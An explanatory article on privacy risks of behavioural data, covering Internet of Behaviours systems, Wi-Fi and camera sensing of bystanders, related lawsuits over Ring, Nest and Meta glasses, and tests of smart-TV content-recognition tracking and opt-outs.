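# Privacy risks of behavioural data: from connected sensors to the prediction of intent

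## The path from sensor to predicted intent

Behavioural data are records of what a person does, physically or online, as opposed to facts the person states, such as a date of birth typed into a form. Examples include a phone's log of its owner's route to work, a television's log of the evening's viewing and a lamp's log of when it went on and off. A single entry is usually of little interest, but companies and governments want these data because software can use thousands of entries to infer who a person is, what that person is like and what they will probably do next.

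Engineers use the term Internet of Behaviours for systems in which connected devices record behaviour, software infers the intention behind it, and the system acts on the inference, for instance by booking a table or raising an insurance premium. The name builds on the Internet of Things, meaning ordinary objects with sensors and a network connection. A product can fit the description without using the name. *Internet of Behaviors*, a survey of the field by Sun, Gan and colleagues (2022), lists YouTube's recommendations, smartwatches and China's pandemic health codes among its examples.

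### From declared behaviour to collected behaviour

Göte Nyman, a psychologist at the University of Helsinki, introduced the term "Internet of Behaviors" on his blog on 16 March 2012. *Towards the Internet of Behaviors in airports with a fog-to-cloud approach* (Salis, 2021) quotes his post, which said people and communities would get "a new means to indicate selected and meaningful behavior patterns". Each pattern would receive an address, as each device on a network does. For example, someone could flag that she was training for a marathon, and a running club could reach her through that address without learning who she was. IEEE SMC's *Internet of Behaviors*, the abstract of an engineering lecture, credits Nyman with this idea of separating behaviour from identity.

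The post also allowed for a less voluntary way of assigning the addresses. Zanoni's *Internet of Behavior* reproduces a longer passage in which outside observers or learning systems may assign them too, and a service may then connect with the person's devices "if they allow it". The permission plainly covers the connection, but it is harder to tell whether it also covers assigning the addresses.

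Little happened until October 2019, when the consultancy Gartner took up the term. It forecast that by 2023 an "Internet of Behavior" would track the individual activities of 40% of people worldwide to influence their eligibility for benefits and services. A year later it added that more than half the world's population would be subject to at least one such programme, commercial or governmental, by the end of 2025. Both dates have passed, but the forecasts are nearly impossible to check because almost any fitness app or loyalty card could count as a programme.

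In Gartner's version, people no longer declare anything themselves; devices collect the "digital dust" they leave behind. The research literature mostly followed Gartner while citing Nyman. *Internet of Behavior (IoB) and Explainable AI Systems for Influencing IoT Behavior* (Elayan, Aloqaily and colleagues, 2021) even describes the 2012 proposal as one about assigning behaviour patterns to devices. Sun and colleagues define the field by its aim to interpret such data through behavioural psychology, then predict behaviour and, if possible, change it. They also concede that current systems cannot accurately identify the hidden intentions behind what people do. Nyman has since turned to machines, assigning addresses to the actions of robots and AI agents in *Behaviora* (2026).

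### A driver leaves the office

*User-Centric Data Management in Decentralized Internet of Behaviors System* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into four steps: sensing, analysis, inference and service. It illustrates them with the example of a driver on the way home from work.

The driver sits in the office car park and sets a route in the navigation system. At the sensing step, the system records only a destination, with a place and a time. This entry goes to the nearest edge server, a computer near the user that processes data in place of a distant data centre. That server shares it with others, including a roadside unit and the gateway in the driver's home. Zhang and colleagues propose a storage scheme in which the servers near the office, along the road and in the home agree on one version of the entry and store copies of it. The scheme uses cryptography to keep the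 driver's real identity separate from the entry.

Analysis compares the new entry with the stored ones. Zhang and colleagues do not specify what this reveals, but it could plausibly show that the driver leaves the office at about this hour and eats on the way on some weekdays. This habit is a new fact that neither place could have supplied alone, because the office records departures and the restaurant records meals.

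The servers use the driver's habit and current route to predict the next stops, a restaurant and then home. Zhang and colleagues extend the inference to the driver's wishes. The driver would like to get home early and rest but still has to eat, so the system recommends a fast-food place without a queue, and a road with little traffic but possibly a bad surface. The driver never mentioned being tired, but the servers now store a guess about the driver's state of mind along with the route.

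The roadside unit then reminds the driver to adjust speed and reserves a table. The home gateway uses the length of the meal or the traffic to estimate when the driver will get home, and sets the temperature and lights to match. Each of these services spreads information further. The restaurant expects a guest, and the gateway holds an arrival time, which also shows how long the house will be empty if the driver lives alone. If the driver doesn't turn up to eat, that creates a new record for the next round of predictions.

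It is a rather optimistic sketch. Zhang and colleagues simulated how quickly the servers reach agreement and how quickly users can authenticate themselves, but did not test whether any server would pick the right restaurant. The whole service depends on that guess, which is the step Sun and colleagues are least confident about.

### Device, edge server and cloud

Where each step runs determines who holds the data. The sensing device is usually in the user's hand, car or home, and the edge server is nearby. The cloud is a remote data centre with far more storage and computing power, and it typically keeps records the longest.

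Salis describes a working system with all three, at Cagliari airport in Sardinia. Travellers installed an app that found their position from the strength of Wi-Fi signals. Eight small computers around the terminal supplied the Wi-Fi and handled the tracking, and a larger machine on site managed flight news and recommendations. Salis calls this on-site layer "fog", which is the same idea as an edge server. A remote data centre ran the heavy analysis and kept the long-term records. In tests with simulated users, the connection to a local machine took under a millisecond, compared with about 30 milliseconds for the cloud. A single local machine slowed down badly as requests piled up, but two sharing the work with the cloud improved response times by about 35% over the cloud alone.

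Speed is a large part of the engineering case for edge servers. They may also improve privacy, but a server near the user is not necessarily under the user's control. The machine in Cagliari also sent data to a dashboard on which airport planners could watch how people moved through the terminal. A user has more control over a home gateway than over a roadside unit, though both count as edge servers.

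The airport app identified each traveller by a random code instead of a hardware number. Such a code is a pseudonym, a stable label that replaces a person's name but still links their records to each other. Salis counts it as a privacy measure, and also values it because it lets the system recognise the same traveller in different areas and so collect more data on their behaviour. He also suggests connecting the airport, railway station, harbour, shopping centres and hospital, and merging the data on what each user does there. The records linked to a single code would then describe a person's life quite closely, even without a name.

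### What people get in return

The case for these systems is strongest when the people being observed want to be. Sun and colleagues describe sensors in elderly people's homes that can raise an alarm in an emergency and may detect the changes in routine that accompany mild cognitive impairment early enough for doctors to help. Cars can warn drivers who show signs of fatigue. Insurers can base a careful driver's premium on actual driving instead of the average for an age group. At the airport, travellers can learn which security queue is shortest, and planners can see bottlenecks and respond better to a fire alarm or a lost child.

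All of this depends on the inference. For example, a system can detect that an old man has failed to get up only if it tracks when he usually gets up.

Other benefits go mainly to the company. Elayan and colleagues list higher profits, better targeting of customers and an end to tedious surveys, though they argue that customers also gain by receiving offers that suit them. For their own demonstration, they used about four years of meter readings from one house in France to model a controller that predicts the next hour's electricity consumption and reduces it when it is too high. They report a reduction of 522.2 kilowatts and a saving of €95.04 over 200 hours, but energy saved over time is measured in kilowatt-hours. If they mean kilowatt-hours, the controller cut the load by an average of 2.6 kilowatts, which is more than most homes draw. The cuts were also only modelled, so no household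 had to live with them. The figure is poor evidence that this technology saves household energy, though that remains a reasonable hope.

### When a record becomes an exposure

Recorded data are what a sensor captures, such as a route, the flip of a switch or a burst of movement. Inferred data are what someone derives from those records, such as an illness or a plan. Zanoni gives everyday examples: the state of a smart lamp shows whether anyone is home and perhaps when they ate, and a call log shows that its owner rang a doctor. The difference matters because a person can know that a lamp is connected and unplug it, but the conclusion that its owner now works from home is stored on someone else's computer. That conclusion may be wrong, and deleting the lamp's log does not delete it.

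Harm can arise in several ways. Disclosure of identity means that someone links a record to the person it describes, as when someone puts a name to the pseudonym in the airport. Inference of traits means deriving lasting characteristics, such as health, income or temperament, that the person never revealed. Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one the person supplied them for. *Digital Privacy in IoT* (2026) gives price discrimination, unsolicited advertising and the sale of profiles without consent as examples.

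Loss of control means that the person cannot see, refuse, correct or stop what happens. It includes being steered without noticing. Elayan and colleagues insist on consent and transparency, but they describe people's reluctance to accept tracking as an "ostrich effect", a discomfort that companies have to remove. Some of those people may have judged correctly that what they get in return is not worth being tracked.

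Secrecy is a poor test of privacy here, since the driver does not want to hide the route from the navigation system. Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, developed a better one in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, an article about the monitoring of people in public. In her theory, privacy is the appropriate flow of information, meaning flow that follows the norms of its social setting, such as medicine, schooling or friendship. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a flow by five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the "transmission principle", which is the condition under which the information passes. If one of them changes, the same data may breach a norm. A video camera in the street records only what any passer-by could see, but people can see a passer-by looking at them and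 cannot see who is watching through the camera.

In the driver's case, the subject is the driver, the sender is the car, the recipient is the navigation service, the information is a route, and the condition is that the service uses it to give directions. If the service passes the route to an insurer, the recipient and the condition both change, even if the driver clicked "accept". Nissenbaum rejects the idea that notice and a click settle whether a transfer is appropriate. Data can move from one setting to another without a breach of privacy if the norms allow it. For example, patients expect a doctor to send their blood to a laboratory.

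Contextual integrity is difficult to apply to raw data, as Nissenbaum herself says. A mouse click, a pulse from a motion detector or a bare GPS coordinate has no evident meaning, so no norm attaches to it, yet inference starts from such data. Once software has used the data to infer a fact about someone's health, the question is whether the rules for the raw data are adequate for that fact. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* raises a different objection, that such a complex standard favours well-funded companies that go to court often over individuals who go once. This is a serious objection to having judges apply the theory, but a weaker one to using its five parameters to describe who sends what to whom.

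### Who may learn something

The recipient is the parameter that changes most easily, and any of these parties can end up in that position:

- The maker of the device or the operator of the service, which usually receives the data by design. The operator may be an employer. Sun and colleagues cite workplaces that used sensors or radio tags during the pandemic to check whether staff washed their hands.
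- An observer of the network, such as an internet provider or someone within radio range of the house. *Digital Privacy in IoT* warns that a nearby attacker can learn about activities in a smart home even when the devices encrypt their data. Zhang and colleagues leave the security of transmission to future work.
- A buyer. This may be an advertiser or insurer, or a data broker, a company that buys, combines and sells personal data about people with whom it has no direct dealings.
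- The state. China's health-code app, as Elayan and colleagues describe it, combined travel history, contacts and body temperature into a coloured code, and the colour could decide whether its holder travelled or went into quarantine.
- Members of the same household. Eleven days after Nyman's post, Brown, Coughlan and colleagues (2012), in *Intergenerational Interpretation of the Internet of Things*, completed a report on how teenagers, parents and grandparents interpret one another's device data. A parent who reads a teenager's log needs no broker and no broken encryption, and already knows whose data it is.

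## What phones, cameras and Wi-Fi signals record about owners and bystanders

Many sensors record bystanders as well as owners. Bystanders neither own the device nor agreed to its use, such as a courier at a doorbell camera, a guest near a router or a stranger in front of someone's smart glasses. A phone can show its owner a permission prompt for some sensors, but a router or doorbell has no such prompt for the people it senses.

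### Phone readings with and without permission

A phone's accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes. A tiny weight on springs inside the chip shifts when the phone speeds up, slows down or tilts, and the chip measures the shift electrically. The gyroscope measures how fast the phone rotates around the same three axes. At 50 readings a second, a common rate for games and fitness apps, together they produce 300 numbers a second, or just over a million an hour. A location chip usually calculates one position a second from satellite signals, and the phone uses nearby Wi-Fi networks and mobile masts where satellite signals don't reach. A smartwatch adds a heart sensor, which shines a light into the skin and measures how much comes back as the blood pulses.

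On Android phones, the need for the user's consent depends on the reading:

| Reading | Usual rate | Does the app need the user's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration and rotation | 5 to 200 a second | No |
| Air pressure, light, magnetic field | Several a second | No |
| Steps | One per step | Yes, since Android 10 (2019) |
| Heart rate | About one a second | Yes |
| Location | About one a second | Yes, and the user can allow only an approximate area |

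These rules are not very consistent. An app must ask the user before using Android's step counter, but it can read the raw acceleration without asking and count the steps itself. Since Android 12 (2021), an app that wants more than 200 motion readings a second has to declare another permission, because fast readings can pick up vibrations from speech. Android grants that permission at installation without telling the user. A 2018 restriction probably protects users more. It blocks apps in the background from getting accelerometer or gyroscope readings unless they display a notification that they are running.

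Apple's rules are similar. An installed iPhone app can read raw motion data without asking the user, but it needs permission to read step counts and activity history. Since 2019, websites in the Safari browser have also needed permission to read motion data. On both systems, people have the most control over location data and very little over raw motion data, which can also help to identify them.

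### How a body changes a Wi-Fi signal

Wi-Fi sensing works on people who carry no device. A router's signal reaches a laptop along many paths, some direct and some reflected off walls, furniture and people. A person who walks across the room blocks some paths and creates others, so the signal arrives slightly changed.

The laptop measures these changes anyway, because it has to correct for them in order to read the data. Each Wi-Fi transmission begins with a pattern that the receiver already knows, spread over many slightly different frequencies. By comparing what arrives with what should have arrived, the receiver works out how much each frequency has weakened and how far its wave has shifted. The resulting table of numbers, one for each frequency and pair of antennas, is the channel state information. Kortz, Paar and colleagues (2026), in *PINsight*, write it as a sum of three parts in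 their work on typing hands. The same sum for a whole body would be

H(t) = D(t) + E(t) + B(t)

where H is the measured channel at time t, D is the part that travels directly, E is the part that bounces off the surroundings and B is the part that touches the body. Sensing software tries to isolate B. When someone walks, B changes with every step.

Channel state information is hard for outsiders to get. It normally stays inside the network chip, and reading it out takes modified firmware that exists for only a few models. Beamforming made information about the channel much easier for them to get. Since Wi-Fi 5, a router with several antennas has been able to adjust their signals so that they reinforce each other at a particular device. To do this, the router needs a measurement of the channel from the device's end, so it announces a measurement and sends an empty test packet. The device measures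 the channel, compresses the result into a set of angles and sends them back as beamforming feedback.

Wi-Fi devices send beamforming feedback without encryption, so anyone within range can record it with an ordinary Wi-Fi card, without the network's password or any contact with the router. One recording device can also collect the feedback from every phone, printer and television on the network, each of which describes the room from a different position. *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which fewer than 6% of deployed Wi-Fi devices allowed anyone to extract channel state information, while over half supported beamforming feedback.

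### The Karlsruhe experiment

Todt and his colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tested whether this feedback is enough to tell people apart. In November 2024 they recorded 197 volunteers from a student panel, with an average age of 23. Each volunteer walked the same path back and forth 20 times at a normal pace, then ten times each with a backpack, with a crate of bottles, through a turnstile and in a hurry. Four receivers in different positions, one in the neighbouring room, sent feedback to the router, and a separate computer outside the network captured it.

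Technical faults limited the usable feedback to 161 people. A normal walk produced about 40 reports at roughly ten a second, with 740 values in each. Todt and colleagues trained a standard neural network for sequences on 80% of the normal walks and tested it on the rest. It identified the right person 99.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for random guessing. The same design was only 82.4% accurate on the full channel state information, which they had for 170 people. The lower accuracy surprised them because the feedback is a compressed version of the same measurements, and they suggest that the compression may remove noise. They also found that discarding reports barely reduced the accuracy, so having the router request feedback less often would offer little protection.

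A network like this can identify people from a quirk of the equipment on the day of recording instead of from their walk. Todt and colleagues tested for this by giving the network recordings of the empty room and checking whether it identified the volunteer who came just before or after. It did so in 2.34% of cases, about the rate expected from guessing.

That is a good check, but it doesn't control for clothes. Each visit lasted up to an hour, so each person presumably wore the same shoes and trousers in the training and test data. The network may well be less accurate for the same person in a winter coat a month later, and Todt and colleagues list long-term robustness as an open question. They also barred baggy clothes, skirts, dresses and heels, and generated heavy traffic to get as many reports as possible. The network could only choose among people in its training data, so it could not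 label someone as unknown, which would be the correct result for most people who walk into a café.

The network's accuracy depended heavily on the receiver's position. When Todt and colleagues trained it on feedback from one receiver and tested it on feedback from another, accuracy usually fell below 5%. The best result was a little over 25%, for two receivers at the same spot but at different heights.

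Kortz and colleagues found the same limit in a different attack, which uses beamforming feedback to work out the PIN that someone types on a phone. An earlier team had reported that its system, WiKI-Eve, found six-digit PINs within 100 guesses in over 75% of cases, even in unfamiliar rooms. Kortz and colleagues built a robot arm with an artificial hand, which typed over a million digits under more than a thousand combinations of conditions, but they could not reproduce the reported accuracy. Their improved version of the attack worked well in a new room or with rearranged objects, but much less well once the phone and router changed position relative to each other. They conclude that earlier results overstate the real-world threat.

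So this method probably suits an observer who can leave a device in one place for weeks, near a router and other equipment that never moves, rather than someone who drives past a house with a laptop. In the main example in *BFId*, a state records people through a café's Wi-Fi on ordinary days, when the phones in their pockets show who is who. It later recognises the same people on their way to a protest, when they have deliberately left their phones at home. The state doesn't need names at first, because it can match two recordings of the same person's walk.

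### The sensing standard and the routers at home

Until recently, Wi-Fi sensing relied on improvised methods that differed between manufacturers. The IEEE, the engineering body that sets Wi-Fi standards, published a common method, 802.11bf, on 26 September 2025, according to IEEE 802.11's *802.11 Wireless Local Area Networks*. The standard lets devices from different manufacturers request and exchange sensing measurements. *SoK* (2025), a review of Wi-Fi biometrics, predicts that this will make recognising people by their gait more repeatable across devices, and lists anonymisation as work still to be done.

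*Towards Lawful ISAC in Cellular Networks* (2026) reports that the standard includes random hardware addresses and secure session keys, and that a router or client processes the data locally. If so, Todt and colleagues, who wrote before the standard was published, were too harsh in complaining that it had no privacy protections. But the same paper finds no rule about where the results may go afterwards. Random addresses also disguise only the phone, and a person's unchanged gait could still identify them.

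The new standard also left beamforming feedback readable. *Path to Diversity* (2026), a guide to practical Wi-Fi sensing, still listed this as an open weakness in January 2026. The IEEE published a separate privacy amendment, 802.11bi, on 23 October 2026. The review *Wi-Fi* (2025) explains that the amendment encrypts the messages a device uses to join a network, because their details can identify the device. Beamforming feedback is a different kind of message, sent after the device has joined. Even if the amendment protects that too, it will help only where both the router and the device support it, and many older devices will keep sending readable feedback for years.

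A much cruder form of Wi-Fi sensing is already on sale. Plume, a smart-home company, has offered it since 2020, and Linksys launched a version in 2021 but later dropped it. By far the largest rollout began on 18 August 2026, when the American internet provider Comcast started bringing WiFi Motion to tens of millions of home routers, as The Next Web's *Comcast is turning tens of millions of routers into motion detectors* (2026) reported. The feature monitors the signals between the router and a few stationary devices, such as thermostats or speakers, and alerts the customer when something disturbs them.

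Comcast says that WiFi Motion cannot identify specific people or track their precise movements, which is believable for the current product. According to Xfinity's *WiFi Motion*, the company's help page for the 2025 version, the software ignores pets by filtering out small disturbances, so it may miss a child who weighs about 40 pounds (18 kg) or less. Even detecting motion is difficult in ordinary homes. *Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2025) describes a deployment on more than 10 million routers that reached 92.6% accuracy after its developers cut false alarms from 63.1% to 8.4%. But the limit is mostly in the software. The Karlsruhe attack needed only the feedback that ordinary equipment already sends, and a provider can update its routers remotely.

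A motion log can be sensitive even without names, since it shows when a home is empty. Comcast reserves the right to disclose the information to third parties without further notice in connection with a law enforcement investigation, a dispute to which it is a party, or a court order or subpoena. Under these terms, an investigation is enough without a court order or subpoena, unless the law requires more. Comcast also recommends lower sensitivity for customers who share walls with neighbours, to avoid unwanted alerts. This implies that one household's router can respond to movement in the flat next door, where nobody turned on motion detection.

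### How a camera recognises a face

The Karlsruhe team needed a whole walk to identify someone, but a camera can do it in an instant. The software finds the face in the picture, measures it and turns the measurements into a list of numbers, called a faceprint. *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), a complaint against the maker of Ring doorbells, gives the distance between nose and mouth, the depth of the eye sockets and the contour of the chin as examples. In most current systems, a neural network learns which measurements to use. It trains on many photographs of each person, learning to produce similar lists for the same face and different lists for different faces.

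To recognise someone, the software calculates how far the new faceprint is from each stored one and reports a match if the distance is below a threshold. Raising the threshold helps it recognise friends in bad light but makes it more likely to mistake strangers for friends. A passport gate compares the traveller only with the photograph in the passport, while a doorbell compares each visitor with everyone in its owner's library, so it has more chances to make a mistake. If each comparison has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly matching two strangers, the chance that a stranger matches at least one person in a library of 50 is 1 − 0.999^50, or nearly 5%.

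A camera that looks for familiar faces has to scan unfamiliar ones too. The software must make a faceprint and compare it with the saved ones before it can tell whether a face belongs to the owner's sister or to someone it has no record of. A company therefore couldn't keep a promise to scan only friends.

A camera that recognises familiar faces must also scan strangers, but it could delete a stranger's faceprint within a second, as soon as the comparison fails. Ring's Familiar Faces feature instead adds the people it detects to a library, so that the owner can label them later and merge repeated sightings of one person. Ring says it stores unlabelled faces for 30 days and labelled faces for 180 days.

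### The suits over Ring, Nest and Meta's glasses

Charles Sigwalt, who lives in Virginia, sued Amazon and its subsidiary Ring in a federal court in Washington state on 1 June 2026. He alleges that Ring cameras took his faceprint without his knowledge when he visited friends and relatives, and that Amazon stores such data in its cloud. He wants to represent everyone in the same position, a group he estimates at millions of people. He believes Ring still holds his faceprint, which a guest would find hard to check.

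Sigwalt also disputes the storage periods. He says customers can cancel their subscription, resubscribe later and find that recognition resumes with the saved profiles. If so, Ring may keep labelled faces for longer than 180 days, but we can infer little from this about how long it keeps the faces of unlabelled strangers.

Amazon says publicly, and told Senator Edward Markey, that owners must switch Familiar Faces on themselves. Markey replied in October 2025 that the system still "forces non-consenting bystanders into a biometric database". Ring has told *The Washington Post* that it will not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, which have strict rules on biometric data. Sigwalt takes this as proof that the company could respect bystanders elsewhere but prefers not to. The exclusions at least show that Ring can switch the feature off by region.

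A suit against Google followed in July, when Virginia residents sued in California over its Nest cameras. They allege that the cameras scan passers-by and store their faceprints without consent, according to Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*. The law firm Baird Holm counts eight claims in its summary, *Doorbell Cameras in Court* (2026), including intrusion upon seclusion and a breach of California's right of publicity. Google does not offer the feature in Illinois either. Elsewhere, its help page leaves camera owners to check local privacy law before saving anyone's face, which makes them responsible for software that Google designed. A later suit alleges that the collection "goes beyond scanning faces", according to Law360's *Google Sued Again Over Nest 'Harvesting' Passersby Data*.

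In a lawsuit against Meta, dozens of consumers allege that the company secretly stores private videos from its smart glasses and uses them to train AI models. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* reports that they have since added claims on behalf of bystanders. The allegations concern what Meta does with the recordings, so they don't depend on whether anyone made a faceprint. Sellers (2026), in *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land*, describes a 230-page complaint that combines wiretapping and product-defect claims, which suggests that no single law fits the situation well.

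All of these are allegations, and at the end of July Baird Holm regarded those against Google as untested. The nearest precedent is a June 2024 ruling in a suit against Arlo, another camera maker. Two DoorDash drivers and a UPS driver from Illinois alleged that Arlo's cameras had scanned their faces at customers' doors without the notice and consent that Illinois law requires. Bloomberg Law's *Privacy Class Action Over ‘Person Detection’ AI Cams Moves Ahead* (2024) reported that Judge Edward Davila refused to dismiss the case. He decided only that the claims were sufficient to proceed, and the drivers could rely on a biometric privacy statute that Virginians do not have.

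### What consent can mean for a bystander

Consent means little for delivery drivers at a front door, because a driver who objects to the camera must either submit to it or fail to deliver the parcel. A sign beside the doorbell would tell drivers about the scan but would not give them a realistic way to refuse. Sigwalt's position is a little better, because friends who have switched on Familiar Faces could warn a guest or turn it off for the evening. Passers-by have no such relationship with the owner, and children among them could not give valid consent anyway.

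A register of people who refuse would not solve the problem. To honour a refusal, the camera has to recognise the person who refused, so somebody has to store that person's faceprint. Wi-Fi sensing is worse, since the people it senses may be behind a wall and have no sign of it.

In Nissenbaum's terms, when a resident looks through the window and sees a neighbour pass, that is an ordinary flow of information. When the doorbell sends the neighbour's faceprint to Amazon, the recipient and the type of information both change, and the neighbour has agreed to neither change. Bystanders can rarely give meaningful consent, so protecting them requires limits on the operator. The camera would have to compare each face on the device, delete it at once if there is no match, and send nothing to the manufacturer. The owner would then lose the list of recurring strangers, which some people buy the camera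 for.

### Lights, blurring and default settings

Manufacturers offer weaker protections. Meta's glasses have a small light that comes on when the camera records. At best, it tells people that a recording has begun, and only if they notice it. *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) tested the indicator lights beside laptop webcams. Fewer than half of the participants noticed the light while working on the computer, and only about one in twenty did while doing a task on paper in front of it. A passer-by several metres from a pair of glasses in daylight seems unlikely to do better, though that is a guess from a different device. Owners can also have the light disabled, which a hobbyist was doing for about $60, the news site 404 Media reported in October 2025.

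Blurring faces protects people more, but only if it happens before anyone makes a faceprint or stores the original. Otherwise it only hides the face from other viewers. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov showed that neural networks could often recognise people in blurred or pixelated pictures if they had trained on other pictures of the same people. Even when a visitor's face is hidden, Google's Nest feature uses body size and clothing colour to help identify them.

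Both WiFi Motion and Familiar Faces are off until the customer turns them on. This protects people as long as most customers leave them off. But only the customer gets to decide, and a courier or neighbour can't see whether the features are on. The company can also change the default. The TechRadar writer Alex Blake has warned that a future update could turn on Comcast's sensing automatically. Comcast has announced no such plan, but people who never chose a router with a motion detector now have one that a change of setting could turn on.

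## How smart televisions track viewing, and whether opting out stops it

A privacy setting protects people only if it works as described. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on televisions, where the setting controls automatic content recognition (ACR), software that identifies what is on screen by matching short samples of picture or sound. *Watching the Watchers* (Mammadov, Joshi and colleagues, 2027) puts the share of American households with an ACR-capable television at 82%.

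The technique dates from 2011 and grew out of Shazam, a phone app that names the song playing in a room. Samsung began building it into televisions in 2012, LG in 2013, and Vizio and Roku in 2014, according to *Watching TV with the Second-Party* (Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues, 2024), an early study that measured what these systems send.

### From the screen to the advertiser

The television copies tiny samples of the picture or sound as it plays them. According to company documents cited by Anselmi and colleagues, Samsung televisions do this every 500 milliseconds and LG televisions every 10. LG told the technology site The Verge that its system uses only sound, according to *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (anoni.net community, 2026). The 10-millisecond interval is consistent with that answer, because films and broadcasts rarely have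 more than 60 pictures a second, and sampling them 100 times a second would copy many pictures twice.

Software on the television then turns each sample into a short code called a fingerprint. A common method for sound splits the sample into pitch bands and compares the loudness of neighbouring bands. The same scene produces nearly the same code on any set at any volume, but nobody can play the code back as sound.

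The television uploads its fingerprints in batches. Anselmi and colleagues saw the LG set contact its server every 15 seconds and the Samsung set once a minute. At the documented sampling rates, one LG batch would cover 1,500 samples and one Samsung batch 120. The server searches a library of films, programmes, advertisements and live channels for the closest match. A run of matches shows which programme was on and roughly when the viewer started and stopped watching it.

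The manufacturer or its advertising partner then sorts households into audience segments, such as people who watch a lot of sport, and advertisers pay to reach them. *Testing Smart TV Tracking* (Côté, 2026), a report for the product-testing site RTINGS, explains that companies can combine viewing data with a household's internet address and demographic data to infer its interests, lifestyle and likely purchases. This business can be worth more than the hardware. *Why Smart TVs Track What You Watch* (O'Keeffe, 2026) gives the example of Vizio, which Walmart bought for $2.3 billion. Vizio made a gross loss on devices but a gross profit on advertising and services.

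Manufacturers often say that they don't record the screen. Samsung told The Verge that its televisions do not capture or store "screenshots, screen recordings, or video recordings". But anoni.net notes that, under Samsung's privacy policy for Taiwan, a set "transfers video snippets or TV tuner information" to determine what people watch. A snippet might show family photographs or a work document, which a fingerprint would not. The difference hardly matters for a film, because the fingerprint is meant to reveal the title.

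### An hour of codes from a Hisense set

Outsiders usually can't read what a television sends, because the set encrypts it. Gabriel Werneck, a software engineer, got further in late 2026 by rooting (taking full control of the software on) a Hisense set sold in Britain. The set ran VIDAA, an operating system used on many Hisense televisions. Markovic (2026) describes Werneck's findings in *Hisense TV keeps tracking what you watch*.

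The automatic content recognition (ACR) software comes from Nexxen, an advertising company, and identifies what is playing from the television's sound. About every 2.7 seconds, it sends Nexxen audio fingerprints, the television's device ID and the name of the app on screen. Nexxen's server replies with a match and a genre. Werneck tested the fingerprint decoding on an open-source film's audio, and the results agreed with 88% of the television's own output.

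Morales (2026), in *Researcher exposes how Hisense smart TVs fingerprint what you watch*, gives the length of each code as 72 bits, or 9 bytes. With one code per message, an hour of viewing produces

3,600 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 1,333 codes, and 1,333 × 9 bytes ≈ 12 kilobytes.

The real traffic must be larger than this estimate, because every message also carries the device ID and other details, and a batch may contain several codes. But an hour of high-definition streaming uses about 3 gigabytes, or 250,000 times the estimate. Even if the real traffic were a hundred times higher than estimated, no owner would notice it on a slow connection or a bill. Each code is only 72 bits long, but that allows about 4.7 × 10²¹ combinations, so two unrelated scenes will rarely share one.

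The device ID is arguably more sensitive than the fingerprints. This pseudonym stays the same in every message, so it links thousands of separate matches into one household's viewing history. Hisense receives a separate stream of app activity, labelled with the set's serial number and hardware address. A voice service also keeps the built-in microphone open, although Werneck saw no outgoing traffic from it.

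Other parties besides Nexxen could receive this information. Northeastern University's *Watching the Watchers* team found a flaw in VIDAA that let them receive ACR results from other people's televisions. They collected data from more than a million sets in three hours, according to anoni.net's account of The Verge's report. Each message contained an audio fingerprint, the input in use and a permanent identifier that the owner cannot reset. VIDAA confirmed the flaw and added a login requirement, but the messages were still unencrypted when The Verge published its report on 4 November 2026.

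### Why a cable does not avoid it

A games console or laptop connected by HDMI, the standard cable for picture and sound, has its own software and privacy settings, but these don't affect ACR. The television samples the picture or sound after it arrives, and ACR can work without identifying the device that sent it.

Anselmi and colleagues measured traffic to automatic content recognition (ACR) servers in one-hour sessions. Their LG set in Britain exchanged about 265 kilobytes with its ACR server while on the home screen, and almost exactly the same amount while playing Netflix or YouTube through its own apps. It exchanged 4,297 kilobytes when showing a laptop or console connected by HDMI, close to the 4,760 for broadcasts from an antenna. On the Samsung set, traffic to the server that probably receives the fingerprints rose from about 9 kilobytes in the apps to 205 over HDMI.

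The laptop was playing YouTube some of the time, so the same service could produce very little ACR traffic in the television's app and a great deal when played from a laptop over a cable. Anselmi and colleagues suggest that copyright or agreements with the streaming companies keep ACR out of the apps. Netflix, for instance, has wanted to be the only one measuring its audience. A television can keep ACR off within the Netflix app, but it may not be able to tell that a picture from a laptop comes from Netflix.

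The amount of data also varied by country. LG's own free streaming channels produced 263 kilobytes an hour in Britain and 4,948 in the United States. Privacy law may be one reason, but Anselmi and colleagues also suggest that the companies may have different contracts with content providers there.

Côté found a similar pattern on a newer LG set, the G5. The television contacted ACR servers at regular intervals while showing the home screen, running apps or playing files from a USB drive. It contacted them much more often when a PlayStation 5 or a laptop was attached, possibly because material from outside devices takes more samples to identify.

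The software can only identify content that is in its library, so it can probably recognise a film or a well-known song in a game, but not a spreadsheet. Even without a match, Werneck points out, each message from the Hisense set would carry the input number and the time, which is enough to record when someone played on a console and for how long. This is an inference from how the software works, because the messages in that analysis came from a test video on the set itself and not from a gaming session, but the LG and Samsung measurements make it quite believable.

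A guest who plugs a laptop into a host's television, like a visitor recorded by a doorbell camera, has not agreed to the data collection. The host accepted the television's terms, perhaps years ago, and the guest may not know that the television sends out any data.

### Three tests of the opt-out

Anselmi and colleagues tested Samsung and LG sets in Britain and the United States. They ran six kinds of session, including antenna, apps and HDMI, first with tracking allowed and then with it refused. After they opted out, all traffic to the known ACR servers stopped. Logging out of the user account made no real difference, which suggests that ACR relies on the set's advertising ID or IP address instead.

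In the experiment, opting out meant changing six settings on the Samsung set and eleven on the LG, including LG's options for voice data, recommendations and advertising across devices. The setting that controls ACR was among them, and changing it alone may have been enough. But the experiment doesn't show what happens when an owner changes only some of the other settings.

Côté tested ten televisions, a monitor and four streaming devices for RTINGS in 2026. After an opt-out, traffic to identifiable automatic content recognition (ACR) servers stopped or fell sharply on the Samsung, LG and Sony televisions. On the other seven, the testers could not separate ACR traffic from other background traffic, so they could not tell whether the opt-out worked.

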